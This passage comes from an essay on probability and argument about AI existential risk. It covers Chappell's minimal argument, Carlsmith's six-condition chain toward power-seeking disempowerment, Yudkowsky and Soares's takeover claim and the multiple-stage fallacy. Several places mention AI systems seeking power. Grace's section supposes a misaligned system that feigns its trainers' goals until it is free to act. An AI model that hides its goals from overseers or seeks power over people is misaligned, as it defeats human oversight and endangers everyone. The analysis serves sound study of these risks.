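The middle figure should have been 95%, but to reach it the typical participant would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide. Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider intervals than the other two methods. The widths were still informative, because people who gave wider intervals tended to make larger errors. They seem to have used width to indicate the rough size of a likely error, not to set limits that were almost certain to contain the truth. An expert who says that powerful AI will arrive "between 2035 and 2040" may mean something equally loose, and a reader who takes the range as a guarantee will be overconfident in it.

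Speakers also have an incentive to be too precise. As Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners can reward a forecast for being informative at once, but can reward it for being accurate only when the facts come in, which is a long wait for forecasts about the middle of the century. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers more precise than their own confidence warranted, even when they could give vaguer ones. When people had the option to answer "don't know", they could avoid this conflict between precision and confidence, which suggests that expert surveys about AI should offer it.

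These experiments describe what people do but do not show that they are right to do it. Numerical estimates also differ from many claims about AI because they can be wrong but close to the truth. The estimate "140–150" is nearly right, which is good enough for most purposes, but someone who wrongly accepts that AI systems will never take control is not nearly right in the same way.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, assign no value to false answers. In their example, a student named Latif has offers from four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chances are 38% that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University (NYU). "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is an odd guess, even though it is much more probable than "Yale" (62%, against 38%). "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, despite being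 slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard". They conclude that a good guess never includes a possibility while leaving out a more probable one.

They derive this pattern by giving each guess the value

P × J^R,

where P is its probability, R is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values information. For J below 1.67 the best guess is to name all four schools. Up to 2.80 it is best to drop NYU, up to 10.25 the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", and above that it is "Yale".

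Applied to the five AI futures, the formula makes "shared benefits" the best guess once J exceeds about 14.8, whereas under Levi's formula no permitted boldness allowed the forecaster to accept it alone. This is reasonable for a guess, because a guesser can name one future while thinking it will probably not happen, and nobody should rely on the guess as if it were established. The two formulas also rank losing answers differently. Dorst and Mandelkern object that when the question is whether Latif will go to Yale and boldness is above 0.76, Levi's formula gives "he will go to Yale" a negative score, below the 0 it gives the contradiction "he will go to Yale and he won't". Levi's formula still selects a consistent answer as the best, but its scores are a poor guide to how good the other answers are. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, explain which guesses are permissible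 without assigning values to them.

Like q, J can take many values, and Dorst and Mandelkern do not try to pick one. They consider "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" equally permissible guesses for people who value information to different degrees.

### The cost of a mistake

When people act on an answer, the consequences of error give them a reason to demand more or less evidence for it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes this definition from Heather Douglas.

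Hempel illustrates the argument with a batch of tablets that may contain too much of a toxic ingredient. Tests give a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe and effective. Accepting the hypothesis and selling the tablets is worth 200 if the hypothesis is true and −1,000 if it is false. Rejecting it is worth −60 if it is true and 300 if it is false. The expected value of accepting is 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −100, and that of rejecting is 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 300 = 30, so the firm should reject the hypothesis even though it is probably true.

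The figures also show how much evidence the firm needs before selling. Wrongly accepting the hypothesis leaves the firm 1,300 worse off than rejecting it would have, and wrongly rejecting it leaves the firm 260 worse off than accepting it. The first mistake is five times as costly, so the firm should sell only if the odds that the tablets are safe are better than five to one, a probability above 5/6. The ratio would be much lower for a batch of belt buckles, so the firm could sell them on much weaker evidence.

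Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI model, and releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The company should then release the model only if its credence that the model is safe is above 0.99, so at 0.98 it should withhold the model. The stakes explain why a small chance of disaster can be enough for action, but it would be strange to say that the company has accepted that the model is dangerous when it is 98% confident that the model is safe.

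### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, bases his reply to Rudner on this distinction. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor might use the vaccine on children and a vet might use it on pet monkeys. The evidence could be strong enough for the monkeys and too weak for the children, so no single decision to accept or reject "this vaccine is free of live virus" suits both. If both followed the stricter standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let each decision-maker combine those probabilities with the consequences of the decision.

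This advice suits arguments about AI risk well because their many audiences have different decisions to make. Using the five credences in the forecaster's table, a safety regulator can prepare for a sudden takeover at 0.05, while an investor can ignore it. If the forecaster announced only "shared benefits, rule by a few or stalled progress", neither reader could work out that the two takeovers together have a credence of 0.20.

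Jeffrey admits that his view has serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considers the objection one of the weightiest against his view. When nobody can defend a single set of probabilities, decision-makers may need methods like those Manski describes, which let them choose a policy without accepting any one of several theories that fit the data.

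Hempel adds that scientists must at least accept the evidence from which they calculate probabilities. In pure science, he thinks, they can also accept hypotheses, guided by values that concern knowledge rather than morals. His point about evidence also applies to the assumptions behind a forecast. The forecaster who reports credences for five futures without accepting any of them has still accepted that there are only five. If AI could cause a disaster that fits none of the descriptions, the table gives it a credence of zero, however bold the reader chooses to be.

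## Arguments for AI risk that assume as little as possible

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities suggests a modest aim for arguments about AI risk. An author can try to show only that disaster is probable enough to matter, and leave open how and when it would happen. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, offers an "ultra-minimal" argument of this kind. It has four premises:

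1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will come within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, there is a serious worry that people will gradually lose power to it.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which warrant urgent investigation and precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might well not survive is enough to count.

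Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants this response. In a footnote, he leaves open what form the response should take, because he is only addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that it destroys humanity. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that humanity would survive it, which falls short of confidence when everyone's life is at stake. That reader's credence in disaster is only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. For Chappell's conclusion to follow for this reader, there must be a duty to act on risks of about one in a thousand.

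The claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time is much bolder than the rest. The conclusion doesn't seem to need it, since someone who suspects that superintelligence is impossible can still give it a 1% chance within five years. But the claim matters to Chappell's defence of the 1%. He asks readers to imagine listing, at the end of history, the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and he finds it incredible that the present would not be among them. If superintelligence is certain to come out of one of 100 such periods, and all are equally likely, each has a 1% chance. If there is only an even chance that it ever comes, each has a 0.5% chance.

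### Replies about probability and about usefulness

The commenter who starts by giving each of many decades a chance far below 1% is fergusq, an AI researcher. Fergusq supports this low starting point by citing Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Progress must have seemed very fast to her, yet a century passed before engineers built the general-purpose computer ENIAC. Chappell answers that Lovelace should have thought continued rapid progress more likely in her time than in an arbitrary decade, while remaining about 99% sure that it would soon hit a hurdle. A person can therefore accept Chappell's 1% and still expect present progress to stall.

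Another commenter, David Mathers, supposes a 25% chance of human-level AI in the next hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and divides that by five to be careful. The result is a 0.5% chance for the next decade, which is lower than Chappell assumes but still seems to Mathers worth worrying about. He admits that 25% may be far too high. He thinks the true chance is above 1% but doesn't know how to prove it to a sceptic.

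Vasco Grilo puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years much lower, at one in ten million. He supports some precautions but sees no urgency. To keep this estimate while accepting Chappell's 1%, he would have to be at least 99.999% sure that superintelligence would not cause extinction within the decade, since 0.01 × 0.00001 is one in ten million.

Fergusq has another objection, which would apply even if the 1% figure were right. Effective altruists often judge a problem by its importance, its neglectedness and its tractability, meaning how much difference extra work would make. Fergusq argues that AI risk is not neglected, because companies, governments and universities already work on it. Fergusq also argues that it is not tractable, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist, or regulate it except by banning AI research. Chappell replies that he doesn't know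 enough about safety research to comment.

Neglectedness matters most to someone deciding where the next donation should go, and Chappell's conclusion is broader than that question. Mathers makes this distinction when he says he is unsure whether effective altruists should fund AI safety but thinks society as a whole should spend something on it. Tractability is harder to set aside. If no research or precaution could reduce the risk, there would be no reason to pay for any, however large the risk. Chappell therefore needs another premise, that people can do something useful about superintelligence before it exists. Many readers will grant this premise, but it is a claim about AI that is not on his list.

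### Averaging over methods

Chappell had earlier defended what he calls x-risk agnosticism, which does not depend on any argument about AI in particular. There are several ways to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe. One can extrapolate from humanity's survival so far, defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments directly. A person who doesn't know which method is best should divide their credence among them, and their overall estimate is then a weighted average. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 90% weight to a method that puts the risk this century at 0.01%, and a 10% weight to one that puts it at 10%. Their estimate is

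0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01.

Almost all of this 1% comes from the method they trust less. Chappell himself leans towards 1% and considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable, though he admits that the numbers are made up. He can imagine an objection that would lower his estimate to 0.1%, but not one that would defeat every method that gives a high risk.

Averaging makes the estimate hard to change, but it does not justify the 10% weight. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to people who simply assign such weights. He mainly criticizes Chappell's use of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If it is true, surviving the present dangers would secure an enormous future, and Chappell argues that even a 1% credence in it makes the stakes high. Thorstad answers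 that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He might give that one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because such claims compete with one another, most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who wants to give one of them 1% has to argue for it. Relying on several such claims lowers the probability further. If a conclusion needs three independent claims with a 1% chance each, its probability is one in a million.

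Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers with similar starting probabilities. He adds that neither side can treat its starting probabilities as the default and demand that only the other side defend theirs.

Thorstad's objection is a good one against detailed claims, such as the time of perils hypothesis, which specifies how high the risk is now, how far it will fall and how long it will stay low. "Humanity might not survive superintelligence" specifies none of this and has few competing hypotheses, so its prior probability need not be tiny. The claim that superintelligence will come within five years is more vulnerable to the objection, because it picks out one short period among many.

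### An argument without probabilities

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* uses no numbers and treats debates about the exact probability of doom as a distraction. It adds to the bold premise about rapid change the claim that such change is hard to steer, especially when the technology is new and when powerful countries, companies, individuals and AI systems have different goals.

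The author then asks what people should want if they accept only that the change could turn out very badly and have no view about where the danger would come from. The answer includes governments, AI companies and public thinkers who can respond sanely to surprises, the deepest possible understanding of AI, peace, and the rule of law. AI systems should also have a chance to make mutually beneficial agreements with people. More speculatively, the author suggests that humanity may need many AI systems wiser than people are now.

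Most of these measures would be good even if AI were harmless, which is why an argument that assumes so little seems to support them. The measures that involve AI systems require further assumptions. Making agreements with AI systems is worthwhile only if they have interests and keep their word. Surrounding people with very capable systems could help if the systems had good goals but be disastrous if they did not, so anyone who recommends it is taking a position on misalignment.

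### What short arguments leave out

Speakers often leave important premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* used language models to reconstruct the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76% of them depended on at least one unstated premise. The speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims and 5% of their forecasts. These figures depend on the assumption that the speakers meant to be coherent, which the models used to fill the gaps. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people are most likely to leave out what they think nobody would dispute.

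Short arguments for AI risk often leave out the step from "possible" to "probable enough". *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) ends by warning that if people build AI systems that surpass them, it "can all end very badly". In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarize a common worry that an AI system with superhuman abilities could pursue any kind of goal, that some goals might require destroying humanity, and that superintelligent AI can therefore "easily" lead to Armageddon. The premises do not support "easily", because they leave open whether a tenth or a billionth of the systems that people actually build would have such a goal.

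We can't conclude anything about what to do from the mere possibility of disaster, because stopping AI could also lead to disaster. An argument for action needs some idea of how likely disaster is and a principle about acting on risks of that size. Chappell states both, so his argument has more premises than the others but leaves less unstated.

The size of the probability matters a lot, even to people who agree on the principle. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction. If the risk is one in a thousand, the precaution saves an average of 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $12,500 per life. If the risk is one in ten million, as Grilo estimates, it saves an average of eight people, at $125 million per life. If fergusq is right that no precaution would reduce the risk, the precaution saves nobody, whatever the probability.

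A principle about small risks also needs a lower limit on probability. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands a person's wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If the person weighs only stakes and probabilities, a large enough reward will outweigh any fixed level of doubt. Chappell is inclined to treat astronomical stakes in such cases as a reason to assign a proportionately negligible probability. He finds existential risk much more credible than the mugger's promise. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that high stakes can't replace an argument that the risk is credible.

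### Two conclusions from ignorance

People who agree that the future of AI is deeply uncertain have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He thinks people who keep arguing about such futures become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything collapses than how a complex world holds together. He concludes that society should "take the plunge", though he supports research on alignment and has funded some.

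Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) describes the fallacy of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He points out that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would find it reassuring that the situation was unprecedented. Past cases do not settle how large the risk is either. No major invention has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%, but Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Listing a hundred possible outcomes does not give extinction a probability of 1%, because anyone could then lower it by thinking of more outcomes.

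Another reason to doubt Cowen's conclusion is that the probabilities of separate scenarios add up. He may be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, since detailed claims usually are. But if there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and 30 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 30%.

Alexander's rule is that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is a nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?". For AI he relies on his own judgement instead, and puts the risk of extinction at 33%. If the rule were applied to AI, the result would depend on the choice of question, as it did in Levi's theory. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection. Even odds between survival and doom make doom 50% likely, while even odds at each layer make it 6.25% likely. Doom is 20% likely if equal credence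 goes to five outcomes, one for each layer that might save humanity and one in which none does. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, argues that for someone in a state of indifference the structure of the layers makes doom more probable than it first appears. A person who has no idea what will happen can't use that ignorance to choose between these figures, but also cannot be 99.99% sure that humanity will survive.

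Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander does not address. Asked whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely, Cowen replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that a country that turned away from AI would face great uncertainty without getting the benefits. If every option is equally uncertain, uncertainty alone is no reason for restraint. But this argument relies on Cowen's forecasts that AI will bring immense benefits, that countries will not cooperate to slow it down, and that waiting would help China. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* points out that he also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that some of the people who predicted it correctly are now worried about controlling AI.

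### Can evidence count against these claims?

Andreessen treats the lack of a test as a reason to dismiss the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm Andreessen Horowitz published in 2023, he asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says the main answer he gets is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

No observation could refute the weakest claims about AI risk, such as "AI might cause a disaster". But the opposite claim, that AI will never destroy humanity, is no easier to test, because only an event that nobody survived could refute it. Demanding falsifiability therefore favors neither side.

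Yarrow Bouchard objected, in the discussion of Chappell's essay, that claims of small probability are also hard to refute. A cautious claim is hard to refute to the extent that it predicts nearly the same events as its denial. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 60%, 2% and 0.002%. If ten years passed without it, the evidence would favour the 0.002% forecast over the 60% forecast by a factor of about 2.5 (1/0.4), but over the 2% forecast by a factor of only about 1.02 (1/0.98).

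The premises behind these claims are often easier to test. *Why They Disagree* compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the podcast and traces each conflict to its root. About two-thirds of the roots are disputes about causes or forecasts, and 19% are disputes about present facts. Only 39% of the premises are about causes or forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does not. Research and experience can narrow that disagreement long before any catastrophe.

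Critics also point to past warnings about harms that did not occur. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) responds that if a danger begins at an unknown point, anyone cautious enough to warn in time will be wrong at first, perhaps repeatedly. Its example is a doctor who warns a patient against an experimental drug, which the patient then takes at 100 mg without harm.

Such failed warnings are evidence that there is no danger, but the next step can still be riskier than the first one was. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and a 5% chance for each of ten increasing doses that it is the first to be fatal. After the patient survives five doses, the probability that the drug is harmless rises from 50% to 67%, but the probability that the next dose is fatal also rises, from 5% for the first dose to 6.7% for the sixth.

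Andreessen's question about the danger zone is still fair. Someone who claims only that AI might be catastrophic cannot say what would show that the catastrophe was near. To do that, they would have to say something about how it would happen.

### Predicting the outcome but not the route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. They say little about how this would happen, and hold that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but the ice cube will melt. Similarly, an amateur can expect to lose to the chess program Stockfish without foreseeing its moves. The book tells a story of one possible takeover, but its argument does not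 depend on the details.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the route open, so their claim is weaker than a prediction of any particular scenario. It is still very strong, because it rules out every future in which people build superintelligence with such methods and survive. It is credible only if nearly all routes lead to the same end, and they need several premises to show this.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers don't design an AI system's goals directly. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding what those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces systems that pursue goals persistently, but not the goals their makers wanted. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy. Humans later invented sweeteners without calories. They argue that a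 superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, would have reasons to take their resources and stop them from building a rival, and would be able to defeat them. In their view, people could not learn from a failure with such a system because they would not get a second attempt.

Much of this belongs to a standard argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out step by step. The paper's version also includes rapid self-improvement and the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Neither version assumes as little as possible. If an argument has four premises with a credence of 0.9 each, the theorem about uncertainties guarantees only that its conclusion has a credence of at least 0.6, but Yudkowsky and Soares want near-certainty.

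Critics attack several of the premises. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, objected to the comparison with evolution because developers can choose what to train for, test the results and try again. He also argued that a system's goals can differ somewhat from what people intended without being catastrophic. Clara Collier, in a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the claim about having only one chance assumes a sudden jump in ability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there will still be a first system able to kill everyone, and that methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one. This is a good reason to worry, but it is a much weaker claim than that the methods will fail.

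*Why They Disagree* reconstructs Yampolskiy's argument, which compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that nobody has ever kept complex software free of faults indefinitely, so nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe. Even if he is right, the tempting inference that disaster is likely doesn't follow, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either.

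Readers can find Yudkowsky and Soares's argument alarming without being convinced by it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole argument is right should put the risk from building superintelligence with present methods at 10% or more. That is far less than the book claims, but still much more than Chappell's argument requires.

To reach a more informative conclusion, an argument has to assume more than that superintelligence would outmatch people. An amateur can predict losing to Stockfish because its programmers built it to win and stronger players have lost to it many times. If the amateur knew only that the program was the better player, and not whether it was trying to win, draw or teach, they could not predict how the game would end.

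## Arguments that make AI disaster depend on a chain of conditions

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI lists such further assumptions and gives each a probability. The report covers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, with a reasonably good understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

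His argument is conjunctive, meaning disaster requires several conditions to hold together. An existential catastrophe happens by 2070 if all six of these conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Probability that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
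| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, say over $1 trillion. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
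| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column comes from multiplying down the third, since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Carlsmith puts difficulty at only 40%. He expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might achieve a lot. He also puts disempowerment at 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still regain control after a disaster of that size.

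He calls these numbers unstable. The total ranges from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high inputs, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the separate conditions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by AI companies such as Anthropic will destroy "the entire future of the human species". This claim is weaker than his 2021 claim because it has no deadline and does not require the six conditions, so it could deserve a higher probability even if he had not changed his mind about anything.

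The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a similar chain in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that it will be possible by 2100 to build AI able to disempower humanity, that people will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned, that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed if it tries. Dung builds the ability to disempower humanity into his first premise, while Carlsmith leaves open whether APS systems could do this and addresses it in his disempowerment premise. The larger difference is that Dung concludes that humanity will be disempowered, and Carlsmith only that there is a substantial chance of it.

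### What separate conditions make possible

When two people disagree about the total, they can use the chain to find which conditions they disagree about. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. He agreed with Carlsmith on incentives, difficulty and damage, but put feasibility at 25% instead of 65%, disempowerment at 20% instead of 40%, and catastrophe at 50% instead of 95%. These changes divide the total by 2.6, 2 and 1.9, or almost ten altogether. David Thorstad gave the lowest total, mainly because he put difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%.

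Critics can also challenge one condition at a time, as Grace (2022) does with a shorter chain in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. In the case she reconstructs, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. She looks for gaps in this reasoning and describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered.

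She objects to the claim about goal-directed systems because the term covers very different kinds of system. A system that always does whatever best promotes its goal has a reason to seize every resource that could help. But a system could also tidy a house reliably by following a huge set of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for new ways to make the house tidy. If the first kind tends to be destructive, buyers have a reason to prefer something closer to the second. In that case, she suggests, the world would contain AI systems that trade shares or direct traffic without trying to control anything else, and nobody would see a system make itself pursue goals more consistently.

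Grace responds to the claim about bad goals by pointing out that people's values also differ, so some difference between an AI system's values and a given person's must be tolerable. Showing that nobody can align AI perfectly is therefore not enough to support the claim. She compares learning values to learning faces: image generators trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing a face from memory might. If AI systems learn values equally well, people who train them to care about what humans care about will mostly succeed.

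That prediction is harder to test than it looks because, as Grace acknowledges, a system with quite different goals might pretend to share its trainers' goals until it was free to act. Such a system would then look the same as one that had learned the right values, so good behaviour in training is weaker evidence about a system's goals than about its abilities.

Some conditions need rewording before anyone can test them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's conditions to related claims, including that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals and that some of these systems will seek power. An experiment can produce a system with unintended goals, but it is far more difficult to measure whether one kind of system would be "much harder" to build than another.

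Evidence can also settle some conditions and leave the rest open. A reader who is certain of feasibility and incentives, but keeps Carlsmith's other figures, would put the probability of disaster at 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Further proof that companies want to build such systems would not raise this reader's estimate.

Carlsmith's conditions can guide a search for precautions, although he does not discuss which ones are available. Research on training could address difficulty, tests before release could address damage, and the ability to shut down misbehaving systems could address disempowerment. Halving the probability of any one condition halves the product, provided the others stay the same. The probabilities alone are therefore not enough to decide which condition to work on, because that depends on how hard it is to halve each one.

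An effort to make one condition less likely may make a later one more likely. Grossi gives the example of nuclear power, where accidents led countries to cut back research that might have produced safer reactors, leaving them with older designs. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI could have a similar effect. If research lost its funding and somebody built such AI anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date.

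### What the product means

Since the six conditions together entail an existential catastrophe by 2070, anyone who shares Carlsmith's credences must give such a catastrophe a credence of at least 5.1%. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(all six hold) + P(catastrophe, but not all six hold).

The last term covers cases such as someone building an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploying one by accident. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate would still exclude catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI systems, such as those in which people misuse AI. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave the six conditions a joint probability of 30% and put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

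The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk, and it doesn't imply a 95% chance of safety. But it is a lower bound only for people who accept the six figures. Aschenbrenner, for example, puts the lower bound at 0.5%.

The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that a conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Subtracting each of Carlsmith's six percentages from 100% and adding the results gives a limit of 215%, which guarantees nothing because uncertainty can't exceed 100% anyway.

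However, his percentages are conditional, while the theorem uses the unconditional probability of each premise. One can get these probabilities by reading each premise as "either an earlier condition fails or this one holds". Such a premise is false only if all the earlier conditions hold and this one fails, so its uncertainty is the drop from one row of the table's last column to the next. Starting from 100%, the drops are 35, 13, 31.2, 7.3, 8.1 and 0.3 percentage points. They add up to 94.9, so the conclusion has a guaranteed probability of at least 5.1%, the same as the product.

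Whether the figures are conditional makes a large difference. If Carlsmith had given the same six numbers as unconditional probabilities, the chance that all six conditions hold could be anywhere from zero to 40%. In Dung's argument, suppose a reader grants that AI able to disempower humanity would succeed if it tried, and gives each of the other four premises 75%. If these are unconditional credences, the four uncertainties of 25% add up to 100%, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as zero. If each is conditional on the premises before it, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

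### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Yudkowsky discussed this forecast after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three errors.

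One error is to ignore what the earlier stages would reveal if they happened. Suppose that six stages have a common cause that nobody can observe. In half of all possible worlds each stage has a 90% chance, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. Each stage considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 1.6%. But the chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

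Once the first stage has happened, the world is probably one of the favourable ones, so the second stage has an 82% chance and the third, if the second happens too, has an 89% chance. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should adjust for this adjust too little, because imagining a surprising event changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

Grossi finds a similar dependence among the four layers of protection described by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. People may have to rely on well-aligned AI systems to oversee other AI systems. If alignment has failed, they can't do this, so oversight has less than an even chance of working. Allowing for this, Grossi calculates a 9.4% chance of doom with even odds for the other three layers, instead of the 6.25% that results from even odds for all four.

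Another error is to treat an optional stage as a required one. The product then gives the probability of only one path to the outcome, and other paths may be just as likely.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, however likely it is. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps pulls the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. A sceptic who wants a lower number can list more steps. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the error is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because the high probabilities they need to give would sound overconfident to them.

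None of this casts doubt on the multiplication rule. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and the same pattern continues for longer chains. The product is exactly right if the conditional probabilities are. The fallacy lies in supplying the wrong ones, or in using the product as the probability of an outcome that could also come about in other ways.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he left out other routes to revival because he thought them far less likely, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that his first version was flawed, because its many categories of "other" problems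 alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. But he argues that two alleged failures, his and Silver's, do not show that the method usually does harm. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will eventually buy something, and he says it works much better there than guessing the final figure directly.

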